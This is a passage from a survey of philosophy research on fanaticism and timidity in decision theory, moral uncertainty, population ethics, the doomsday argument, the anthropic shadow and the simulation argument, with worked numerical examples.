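| Larger | n + N lives | 0 | 0 |

On a timid theory, Larger is not better than Likelier in some case like this, because Larger lowers the probability of a payoff from p + q to p. But suppose the n lives in the first column are in another galaxy, and our choice doesn't affect whether they exist. Then Likelier adds n lives with probability q, and Larger adds N lives with probability p. Larger offers a trillion times as many lives with over a trillion times the probability, and would obviously be better if the other galaxy were empty. It is hard to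 believe that the distant lives could change this.

Adding the same distant prospect to two options should not affect which is better. This principle looks like separability applied to prospects. In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) shows that it can't be true in general if all that matters is the number of happy lives, because it conflicts with stochastic dominance, the principle that a prospect is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some level.

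The proof uses a lottery W in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If this takes k tosses, W creates 2ᵏ happy lives. Two other lotteries, X and Y, have the same probabilities as W but create one fewer life in each outcome, so W is better than either. A second coin is also tossed. If it lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many lives as W. If it lands tails, these numbers are swapped. Either way, X and Y together create exactly twice as many lives as W. Yet by separability, two copies of W, one here and one in a distant galaxy, should be better than X here and Y there.

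Restricting separability to prospects with finitely many outcomes avoids the contradiction, and the argument about galaxies needs only this restricted version. But Russell asks what could justify the restricted principle without also justifying the general one. Beckstead and Thomas say that modest violations of separability may be acceptable, and object only to the dramatic ones that come with timidity. Their case involves just three possible states, and the timid verdict on it still seems strange. Russell's result, however, removes the most natural explanation of why that verdict is wrong.

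Wilkinson (2022) argues in *In defense of fanaticism* that fanaticism is the better option because its alternatives are so implausible. One argument uses our uncertainty about how well life went in the ancient Indus Valley. If fanaticism is false, there are cases in which a risky option is no better than a safe one by itself, but becomes better when we add this uncertainty to both. Years of research could remove the uncertainty, but whatever the researchers found, the risky option would then be no better than the safe one. So people who reject fanaticism must sometimes rank options differently from how they already know they would rank them if they learned more.

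Tarsney (2023) points out in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that few real choices are between a sure thing and a tiny chance. Voting, for example, can slightly raise a candidate's chance of winning, but that chance may already be about a half. People who dislike fanaticism would presumably say that some sure benefit is better than a small enough shift in probability, whatever the starting point, but this leads to a cycle.

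Suppose the sure benefit is one extra happy day, and a shift of one in a million is small enough. There are a million equally likely states, and a person starts with 1,000,001 happy days in each. Each trade adds a day in every state but takes away 1,000,001 days in one of them, a different one each time. An anti-fanatic accepts every trade. After a million trades, each state has gained 1,000,000 days and lost 1,000,001, so the person is certain to have one day fewer than at the start.

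Neither bounded utility nor tail discounting leads to such cycles, so neither can rule out fanatical choices about small shifts. Tail discounting, for instance, treats a small change to a probability of one half just as expected value theory does. Tarsney suggests that people who find fanaticism counterintuitive should leave some pairs of these options unranked, so that neither is preferable to the other. This avoids the cycle but does not escape the trilemma, because timidity requires only that the safer prospect is not worse. A transitive view that leaves the prospects unranked is therefore still timid, and the objections from the raffle and the distant galaxy still apply.

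### The costs of recklessness

Beckstead and Thomas allow that intuitions against recklessness may be unreliable, since nobody can grasp arbitrarily large payoffs, but their main objections are more theoretical. On a reckless theory, we can choose payoffs so that a half chance of x₁ is better than x₀ for sure, a quarter chance of x₂ is better than x₁ for sure, and in general a 1/2ⁿ chance of xₙ is better than xₙ₋₁ for sure. A gamble that gives each xₙ with probability 1/2ⁿ generalises the St Petersburg gamble, which has an infinite expected value.

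G never turns out worse than a ticket that gives only the 1/2ⁿ chance of xₙ, so it is at least as good as that ticket, and therefore better than xₙ₋₁. This is true for every n, so G is better than each of its own possible outcomes. But very plausibly, a prospect that is better than every possible outcome of another is better than that other prospect. This principle implies that G is better than itself. A reckless theory must violate either this principle or the even more compelling one that an option is at least as good as another if it is certain to turn out at least as well. Such problems were already familiar for expected utility theory with unbounded utilities, but the new argument does not rely on expected utility theory.

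Russell uses gambles like G to answer Wilkinson, whose argument about the Indus Valley seems to depend on the principle that if one option would be no better than another whatever we learned, it is no better now. If one of two independent gambles of this kind has slightly better prizes, it is better before either is played. But once we learn its result, whatever that is, we would rather have the other gamble, still unplayed. The principle is therefore false if fanaticism is true, so it can't support fanaticism. A weaker principle might, but Russell thinks it is too early to be confident either way.

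Recklessness also leads to what Beckstead and Thomas call infinity obsession, the view that any chance of an infinite payoff, however tiny, is better than any guaranteed finite payoff. For example, a reckless person prefers a one-in-a-trillion chance of some huge finite payoff to 100 happy years. The same chance of an infinite payoff is at least as good as that gamble, so it is also better than 100 happy years. With slightly stronger assumptions, even a tiny increase in the probability of an infinite payoff outweighs any finite consideration.

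In practice this might not change many decisions, because whatever helps future people to flourish may also give them the best chance of achieving something infinitely good. But the reasons would be very odd. The main reason not to smoke might be that you could then live until someone discovers how to give you infinite value, and lung cancer would be a relatively minor concern. A civilisation that was almost certain that infinite value is impossible might still spend nearly all its resources looking for it, rather than building a utopia.

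In *Saving Fanaticism*, Kowalczyk offers a newer argument for a fanatical view limited to saving lives. A volcano threatens one person on a small island and four on a large one. A rescue boat is certain to reach the small island if it goes there, but has only a one-in-three chance of reaching the large one. Suppose nobody knows who is where, and each of the five is equally likely to be the person on the small island. Heading for the small island gives each person a 1/5 (3/15) chance of survival. Heading for the large island gives each person a 4/5 × 1/3 = 4/15 chance, which is better for everyone. Knowing who is where shouldn't matter, because it doesn't change how many people survive.

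Suppose there are n people on the small island and m on the large one, and the probability of reaching the large one is p. Trying for the large island is better whenever pm is greater than n, and however small p is, a large enough m makes this true. The argument does not assume that individuals should take long shots with their own lives, since each person simply gets a higher chance of surviving. It therefore does not apply to the devil's trades, but it makes timidity about the number of lives saved harder to defend. The premises conflict, however, when infinitely many people might exist. Kowalczyk suggests that "better" is indeterminate in those cases, and that fanaticism is true on every way of making "better" precise.

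### Moral uncertainty

Even people who think that timidity is probably correct may have to be reckless. Suppose that someone has some credence in each of several theories of value, and that each theory ranks prospects by the expectation of a utility function uᵢ. The person's own preferences also maximise the expectation of some utility function u. And if every theory ranks A at least as high as B, and at least one ranks it higher, the person prefers A. Beckstead and Thomas apply the theorem that Harsanyi proved in 1955, with theories in place of people, to show that

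u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ,

where every αᵢ is positive. If u₁ always lies between 0 and 100 but u₂ has no upper limit, then u has no upper limit either, however small α₂ is. So the person's preferences are reckless, provided that the theories agree that more of the good in question is never worse.

Having no credence at all in recklessness is hard to justify. But one could also take the result as an objection to treating moral uncertainty in this way. Some philosophers think that people should follow the theory they find most likely, and others deny that there are any interesting norms for such cases. Thomas's *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry with Tarsney and MacAskill covers the wider subject.

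Beckstead and Thomas do not say which part of the trilemma to accept. They are not inclined to give up transitivity, and they say little about the arguments for and against it. But they think it would be fair to become more confident that "better than" is not transitive, because they have raised new problems for the alternatives and none for that view.

### Making a difference

A timid person might try to keep their choices from depending on distant galaxies by considering only the difference that their own actions make. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, working paper 2022, published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024) explains what is wrong with this. The difference that an action makes, in the paper's main sense, is how much better the outcome is than if the agent had done nothing.

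Many donors split their money between charities, or prefer a reliable charity to one that will probably achieve nothing but might do enormous good. They often explain this as risk aversion. Suppose two charities each have an independent 50% chance of doing no good. Giving everything to one carries a 50% risk of making no difference, while splitting the money reduces that risk to 25%. But this is a risk to the donor's own impact. Aversion to risk about how well the world goes does not support the same choice, and may even support the opposite one.

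The two kinds of risk aversion have different implications in the following case, which depends on a fair coin toss. The numbers measure how good the world is.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 21 |

A gives equal chances of 10 and 20, and B gives equal chances of 10 and 21. For anyone who cares only about how good the world is, B is better by stochastic dominance. But A is certain to make a difference of 10, whereas B makes a difference of 0 on heads and 21 on tails. If a donor's utility is the square root of the difference they make, A has an expected utility of √10, or about 3.16, and B has ½ × √21, or about 2.29, so the donor chooses A.

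The same attitude can guarantee that a group does less good than it could have. Suppose two people each choose between a safe project, which does as much good as saving 1.9 lives, and a risky one, which has an equal chance of saving four lives or none. The risky projects are linked so that exactly one of them would succeed. If each person dislikes risk to their own impact, both may choose the safe project, and together they do as much good as saving 3.8 lives. If both had chosen their risky projects, they would certainly have saved four.

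People who care only about the good can also fail to coordinate, for instance because they have false beliefs about what others will do. But people who want to make a difference themselves can agree on all the facts and still do worse, because each cares about their own part in the result. Greaves and colleagues conclude that such preferences are not purely benevolent, but do not call them morally wrong. Someone who simply maximises the expected difference they make does not have this problem, and would choose B in the first case. Greaves and colleagues suggest that people who still prefer A may want their own lives to be more meaningful.

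## The value and likelihood of a long future

Total utilitarianism makes preventing human extinction extremely important, because the people who might live in the future vastly outnumber those alive today. Thomas has examined two views that seem to avoid this conclusion, the asymmetry and average utilitarianism. Thomas has also written three other papers on what people can learn from their own existence, including whether it shows that humanity will die out soon.

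### The asymmetry

According to the asymmetry, we ought to avoid creating bad lives but need not create good ones. If so, nobody has a duty to prevent extinction just so that trillions of happy people can exist.

Uncertainty makes this view hard to develop into a full theory. Suppose a child would have a 99% chance of a good life and a 1% chance of a terrible one. If the chance of a terrible life counts against having the child and the chance of a good life doesn't count in favor, having the child is wrong unless other people benefit enough. We could instead judge the child's prospects as a whole, and these seem good. But if a million couples have such children, about 10,000 of the children will almost certainly have terrible lives, and we would have to decide whether the good lives of the others make this acceptable.

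In *The asymmetry, uncertainty, and the long term* (2019), Thomas proposes "supervenience principles" that reduce any choice under uncertainty to choices whose outcomes are certain, so a view about the certain cases determines what to do about risks. In the version published in 2022, Thomas also argues against existing approaches.

Another problem arises even without uncertainty. Suppose we must choose one of three options, each of which creates two people with good lives.

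| | Ann | Bob | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | never exists |
| Second | never exists | 2 | 1 |
| Third | 1 | never exists | 2 |

When we choose between First and Second, we have no duty to create Ann or Cal, but Bob exists either way and is better off in Second, so it seems we ought to choose Second. By the same reasoning, we ought to choose Third over Second, because of Cal, and First over Third, because of Ann. The relation "ought to choose A over B" is therefore not transitive, and Thomas suggests a new way to deal with this.

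The asymmetry's implications for extinction depend on whether good lives can offset bad ones. A long future would almost certainly contain some terrible lives. If good lives have no weight, those terrible lives count against humanity's survival, and only the interests of people who will exist anyway count in its favour. If good lives can offset bad ones but we have no duty to create them, a mostly happy future is acceptable but not required. Under either version, the prospect of more happy people does not make survival more important, but we do have reason to prevent futures full of suffering.

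A common explanation of the asymmetry is that people with bad lives can complain about having been created, whereas people who never exist can't complain. In *The Procreation Asymmetry, Improvable-Life Avoidance, and Impairable-Life Acceptance*, Thornley raises two problems for such theories, one of which is an especially acute version of a known difficulty. In a simple case of that difficulty, parents can have no child, a child at level 5, or the same child at level 10 by making an enormous sacrifice. A child at level 5 could complain about missing out on level 10, but if there is no child, nobody can complain. A theory that simply minimises complaints therefore forbids creating a child with a good life because that life could have been better. Applied to whole generations, it could favour extinction over a good future for the same reason.

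### Averages in a large world

Average utilitarianism also seems to make extinction less important. Suppose ten billion people exist at welfare level 1. Raising them all to level 2 doubles the average, while adding any number of new people at level 1.5 keeps the average below 1.5. Total utilitarianism prefers adding people if enough are added.

In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2024) show that this contrast disappears if the choice leaves a large enough "background population" unaffected. For example, 10 people at level 10 have a higher average than 1,000 people at level 6. But if a million people already exist at level 5, adding the 1,000 raises the overall average to about 5.001, while adding the 10 raises it only to about 5.00005.

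In general, if N people exist with an average welfare of c, adding n people with an average of a raises the overall average by

n(a − c)/(N + n).

When N is much larger than n, the denominator is nearly the same for every option, so the ranking depends on n(a − c), which is 1,000 for the first group and 50 for the second. Average utilitarianism then gives the same ranking as critical-level utilitarianism with a critical level of c. That view is additive, meaning that it adds up a separate contribution from each person. Tarsney and Thomas also give a formula for how large the background must be, and in this example 43 people at level 5 are enough.

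Views like Ng's, on which extra people matter less as the population grows, converge in the same way. Many egalitarian views converge with prioritarianism. One such view takes the total welfare and subtracts the population size times a quarter of the average welfare gap between two people. If the background population is huge and everyone in it is at level 5, a new life at level w contributes about w − ½|w − 5|. An extra unit of welfare then counts three times as much below level 5 as above it.

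Tarsney and Thomas describe one exception, a view that ranks people from worst off to best off and gives each person's welfare a fixed fraction of the weight given to the person before. On this view, when the background population is large, adding one excellent life just below the highest existing welfare level can be so bad that no number of even better lives makes up for it, a result they call "crazy".

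The real background population is plausibly very large. Tarsney and Thomas assume that at least 10¹¹ wild mammals have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that a tenth of them died each year. That gives 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals, compared with fewer than 10¹⁰ humans alive today. Giving animals less weight because they have shorter lives and fewer neurons still leaves a weighted total of about 10¹³. If intelligent life is common elsewhere, the background population may be larger than any population humanity could produce, but this is much more speculative.

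An average utilitarian might reply that only people we can still affect should count. Tarsney and Thomas object that agents with the same theory and information would then work against each other. Suppose one agent creates either a short life at level 0 or a later life at level −1. A second agent, who ignores any life that is already over, then creates either three lives at level 5 or one at level 6. If the first agent chooses the life at 0, the second will create the one at 6, for an average of 3. If the first chooses the life at −1, the second will create the three at 5, for an average of 3.5. So the first agent creates the life at −1, although both agents would prefer the life at 0 followed by the three at 5.

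They measure the importance of an existential catastrophe, defined here as one that drastically reduces the future population, by how much average welfare the current generation could give up per unit of reduced risk without making things worse overall. In their example, 10¹⁰ people are alive at welfare level 1, a catastrophe has a probability of one half, and avoiding it would add 10¹⁷ people with an average welfare of 2. The background population has an average welfare of 0, and they rank prospects by expected value.

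| View | Background population | Welfare worth giving up per unit of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Average utilitarianism | 0 | 2 |
| Average utilitarianism | 10¹³ | 4,000 |
| Average utilitarianism | 10²⁰ | 20,000,000 |
| Critical-level utilitarianism | any size | 20,000,000 |

With the largest background, reducing the risk by one in a billion is worth about 2% of everyone's current welfare. With the middle one, the catastrophe is still very important under average utilitarianism, but it would not be much more important if the future were larger. Tarsney and Thomas conclude that arguments from the size of the future may succeed in practice even if additive axiologies are false. By the same reasoning, if future people would be worse off than the background average, average utilitarianism can imply that their existence is very bad.

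Large background populations also weaken one reason for preferring average utilitarianism, which is that it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion when applied to whole populations. Against a large background with an average welfare of 0, average utilitarianism implies that adding enough lives barely worth living is better than adding any given number of wonderful ones. Tarsney and Thomas find this nearly as counterintuitive as the original conclusion, and acknowledge that Dean Spears and Mark Budolfson had made a similar point for an even broader range of views.

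### The doomsday argument

Suppose humanity has an equal chance of dying out early, after 200 billion people have lived, or late, after 200 trillion. Somebody learns that they are roughly the 100 billionth person to be born. If they were equally likely to be any of the people who ever live, the probability of having that birth rank is one in 200 billion if humanity dies out early and one in 200 trillion if late. The evidence therefore favours early extinction by 1,000 to 1, and their confidence in it should rise from 50% to about 99.9%. This is the doomsday argument, which the philosopher John Leslie developed and attributed to the physicist Brandon Carter.

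In *Doomsday and objective chance*, Thomas (2021) replies that someone who knows their birth rank should still have a credence of one half in early extinction. The reply depends on David Lewis's Principal Principle, roughly that people's credences should match the chances they know about. Thomas revises the principle to deal with two kinds of exception.

One kind involves names and words like "I". Suzy uses the name "Topper" for whichever side of a fair coin will land face up. She is certain that Topper will come up, but Topper is either heads or tails, and each has a chance of one half. The principle should therefore apply only to hypotheses that describe the world in neutral terms. The other kind arises when people don't know who or when they are. If E and H are neutral, and f gives the known chances, the revised principle is

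Cr(H | E and I am G) = f(H | E),

where Cr is the person's credence, and "I am G" picks out exactly one person and time in every world compatible with E. In the example, "I am the 100 billionth person" does this, at least if we assume that everyone has the same lifespan and treat each life as a single unit of time. The chance of one half therefore applies after the person learns their birth rank. Before that, they should have been 99.9% confident that humanity would die out late. This sounds absurd, but they would have been in the strange position of having no idea who they were, and Thomas thinks we should not be too worried by surprising results about such a position.

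The same principle gives an answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers wake Beauty on Monday, and if a fair coin lands tails, they erase her memory of waking and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she can't tell which day it is. If she learned that it was Monday, she would know exactly where she was in each possible world, so her credence in heads should then be 1/2. This means that "heads and Monday" must already be as likely as "tails and Monday". If she learned instead that either the coin landed heads or it was Tuesday, the same reasoning would apply, so "heads and Monday" is also as likely as "tails and Tuesday". Each of the three therefore has a probability of 1/3. "Halfers", who think that her credence in heads should be 1/2 when she wakes, must either deny that the chance applies once she knows it is Monday, as Lewis did, or give up the standard rule for updating on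 evidence.

*The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (Olum 2000) defends an older reply to the doomsday argument, that a person is much more likely to exist at all if their species is long-lived. The fact that one exists then favours late extinction by 1,000 to 1, which cancels out the evidence from birth rank. Thomas finds the motivation for this reply shaky, because it seems to require that the world's population is a random selection from a stock of possible people. Even if that were true, people might be able to know that they exist without any evidence, in which case their existence can't support one hypothesis over another.

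Thomas has answered only the version of the doomsday argument that begins with known chances. If someone simply judges early and late extinction equally likely before considering who they are, the argument does seem to work, though it is unclear why anyone should trust that judgement. Duplicates are another difficulty. Suppose the larger population consists of many distant groups of people, all exactly like the smaller population. Nobody could then work out which group they belonged to, and they should be very confident that the larger population is the actual one. Thomas accepts this, but adds that it makes no difference to an ordinary coin toss, because the toss doesn't affect how many duplicates anyone has.

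In *Doomsday rings twice*, Mogensen (2020) considers a related argument without the original's flaw. People who live at a turning point in history would be among the most important people ever if humanity survived for a very long time. Since it is unlikely in advance that we are so important, we should become more confident that humanity won't last. We could instead become less confident that we can affect the distant future.

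### The anthropic shadow

Geological records seem to provide better evidence about extinction than birth ranks do, but Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argue that the historical record leads us to underestimate the risk of events that would wipe out all life on Earth. This is because nobody here could discover such an event in Earth's past. They call these unobservable histories the "anthropic shadow".

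In one of their examples, a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening in each period, and life has a 10% chance of surviving it. Histories with few catastrophes are more likely to leave survivors. In a period that life survives, the probability that a catastrophe happened is

0.05/(0.5 + 0.05) = 1/11.

The survivors should therefore expect to find catastrophes in about one in eleven periods, although the true rate is 5.5 times as high. It may seem, then, that people who find a frequency of 1/11 should multiply it by 5.5.

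Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this ignores the evidence that survival provides about the catastrophe rate. Suppose the true rate is either 1/11 or 1/2 per period, and the record shows exactly one catastrophe in eleven periods.

| | Probability if the rate is 1/11 | Probability if the rate is 1/2 | Evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives all eleven periods | 39% | 0.14% | 1/11, by about 281 to 1 |
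| Exactly one catastrophe, given survival | 9.9% | 39% | 1/2, by about 3.9 to 1 |
| Both | 3.9% | 0.054% | 1/11, by about 72 to 1 |

Given survival, the observed frequency favours the higher rate, but survival itself favours the lower rate much more strongly. Someone who starts from even odds and takes both into account should be about 99% confident in the lower rate. The overall ratio of 72 to 1 is the same as we would get by tossing a coin eleven times, seeing one head, and comparing a bias of 1/11 with a bias of 1/2. Once we know how many catastrophes there were, we learn nothing more about how often they happen from the fact that none was fatal. With a long enough record, we should be confident that the true rate is close to the observed one.

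Thomas argues that Earth's survival is evidence of a low rate of fatal catastrophes, and that it doesn't matter in itself that we could not have observed one. He imagines Jill, a Martian who would exist whatever happened on Earth, and Jack, an Earthling with the same information about Earth's history. Jill can obviously treat Earth's survival as evidence of a low rate. Jack can too, because the only relevant difference in their evidence is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, which has no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt.

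Like the reply to the doomsday argument, this depends on when credences should match known chances. Thomas applies the chances to people who already know who they are. Someone who applied them before knowing who they were would reach a different result, because fatal eruptions reduce the number of people who ever exist.

Thomas finds a similar mistake in a 2019 estimate of humanity's natural extinction rate by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall. Humans have survived for 200,000 years, which supports an annual rate of 1 in 100 million over one of 7 in 100,000 by about a million to one. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues worried that if a species needs a long time to evolve observers, any observers would find a long past, whatever the rate. Their correction takes it as given that humans survived long enough to become observers. But that survival is itself strong evidence of a low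 rate, and including it leaves the original estimate unchanged.

### The simulation argument

Bostrom argued in 2003 that a civilisation with enough computing power could simulate whole worlds, with conscious people in them, on an enormous scale. If simulated people greatly outnumber everyone else, it seems that we are probably simulated. This matters for the long term because the simulation might end. Jenkins argued that it would be futile to plan beyond the date when such simulations become widely available.

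This argument requires evidence that most people are simulated, which is hard to get because people inside a simulation have little information about the world outside it. *Simulation Expectation* (Thomas 2024) offers a new argument that we are much more likely to be simulated than not. Its premise is instead that if we are not simulated, the expected ratio of simulated to non-simulated people is high, counting only people whose worlds are broadly like the Earth of the 21st century. We can use ordinary evidence to estimate this ratio, because if we are not simulated, the world we observe is the one in which people might build the simulations.

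Suppose that, if we are not simulated, there is a 90% chance that nobody like us is simulated and a 10% chance that there are 100 simulated people for every non-simulated one. The expected ratio is 10, even though the actual ratio is probably zero. There are three possibilities to compare:

- we are not simulated, and nobody like us is (relative probability 9);
- we are not simulated, but 100 times as many people like us are (1);
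- we are simulated, in a world of the second kind (100).

The first two come from the 90% and 10% chances. The last comes from assuming that, if we know only that we are one of these people, we are equally likely to be any of them. The odds that we are simulated are therefore 100 to 10, or 10 to 1. There may be other ways of being simulated, so Thomas proves in general that the odds are at least as high as the expected ratio.

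The argument also assumes that the rest of our evidence makes little difference. Brian Weatherson raised a problem for this assumption when discussing the older argument. We seem to know that the universe is vast and mostly lifeless, while most simulations would probably only make it look that way. If that knowledge counts as evidence, it supports the view that we are not simulated. Thomas tentatively suggests that the high odds of being simulated may prevent us from knowing that the universe is as it appears. Or we may know it, but it could still be reasonable to give up the belief.

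Bostrom and Preston Greene think we should become confident that we are simulated if we discover a laboratory running huge numbers of simulated worlds, or if we are about to run them ourselves. Greene makes a similar claim in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* about merely believing that our civilisation will one day run many simulations of its ancestors. Thomas disagrees about the laboratory. Suppose one original world runs 100 simulations and each of those runs 100 more. About 99% of all the worlds then contain no simulations, so finding simulations in our own world could be evidence that we live in the original one. Suppose instead that we could be sure only that our world appears to contain simulations. This would strongly support our being simulated only if simulated people were much more likely than others to see apparent simulations, and Thomas sees no reason to think they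 would be.
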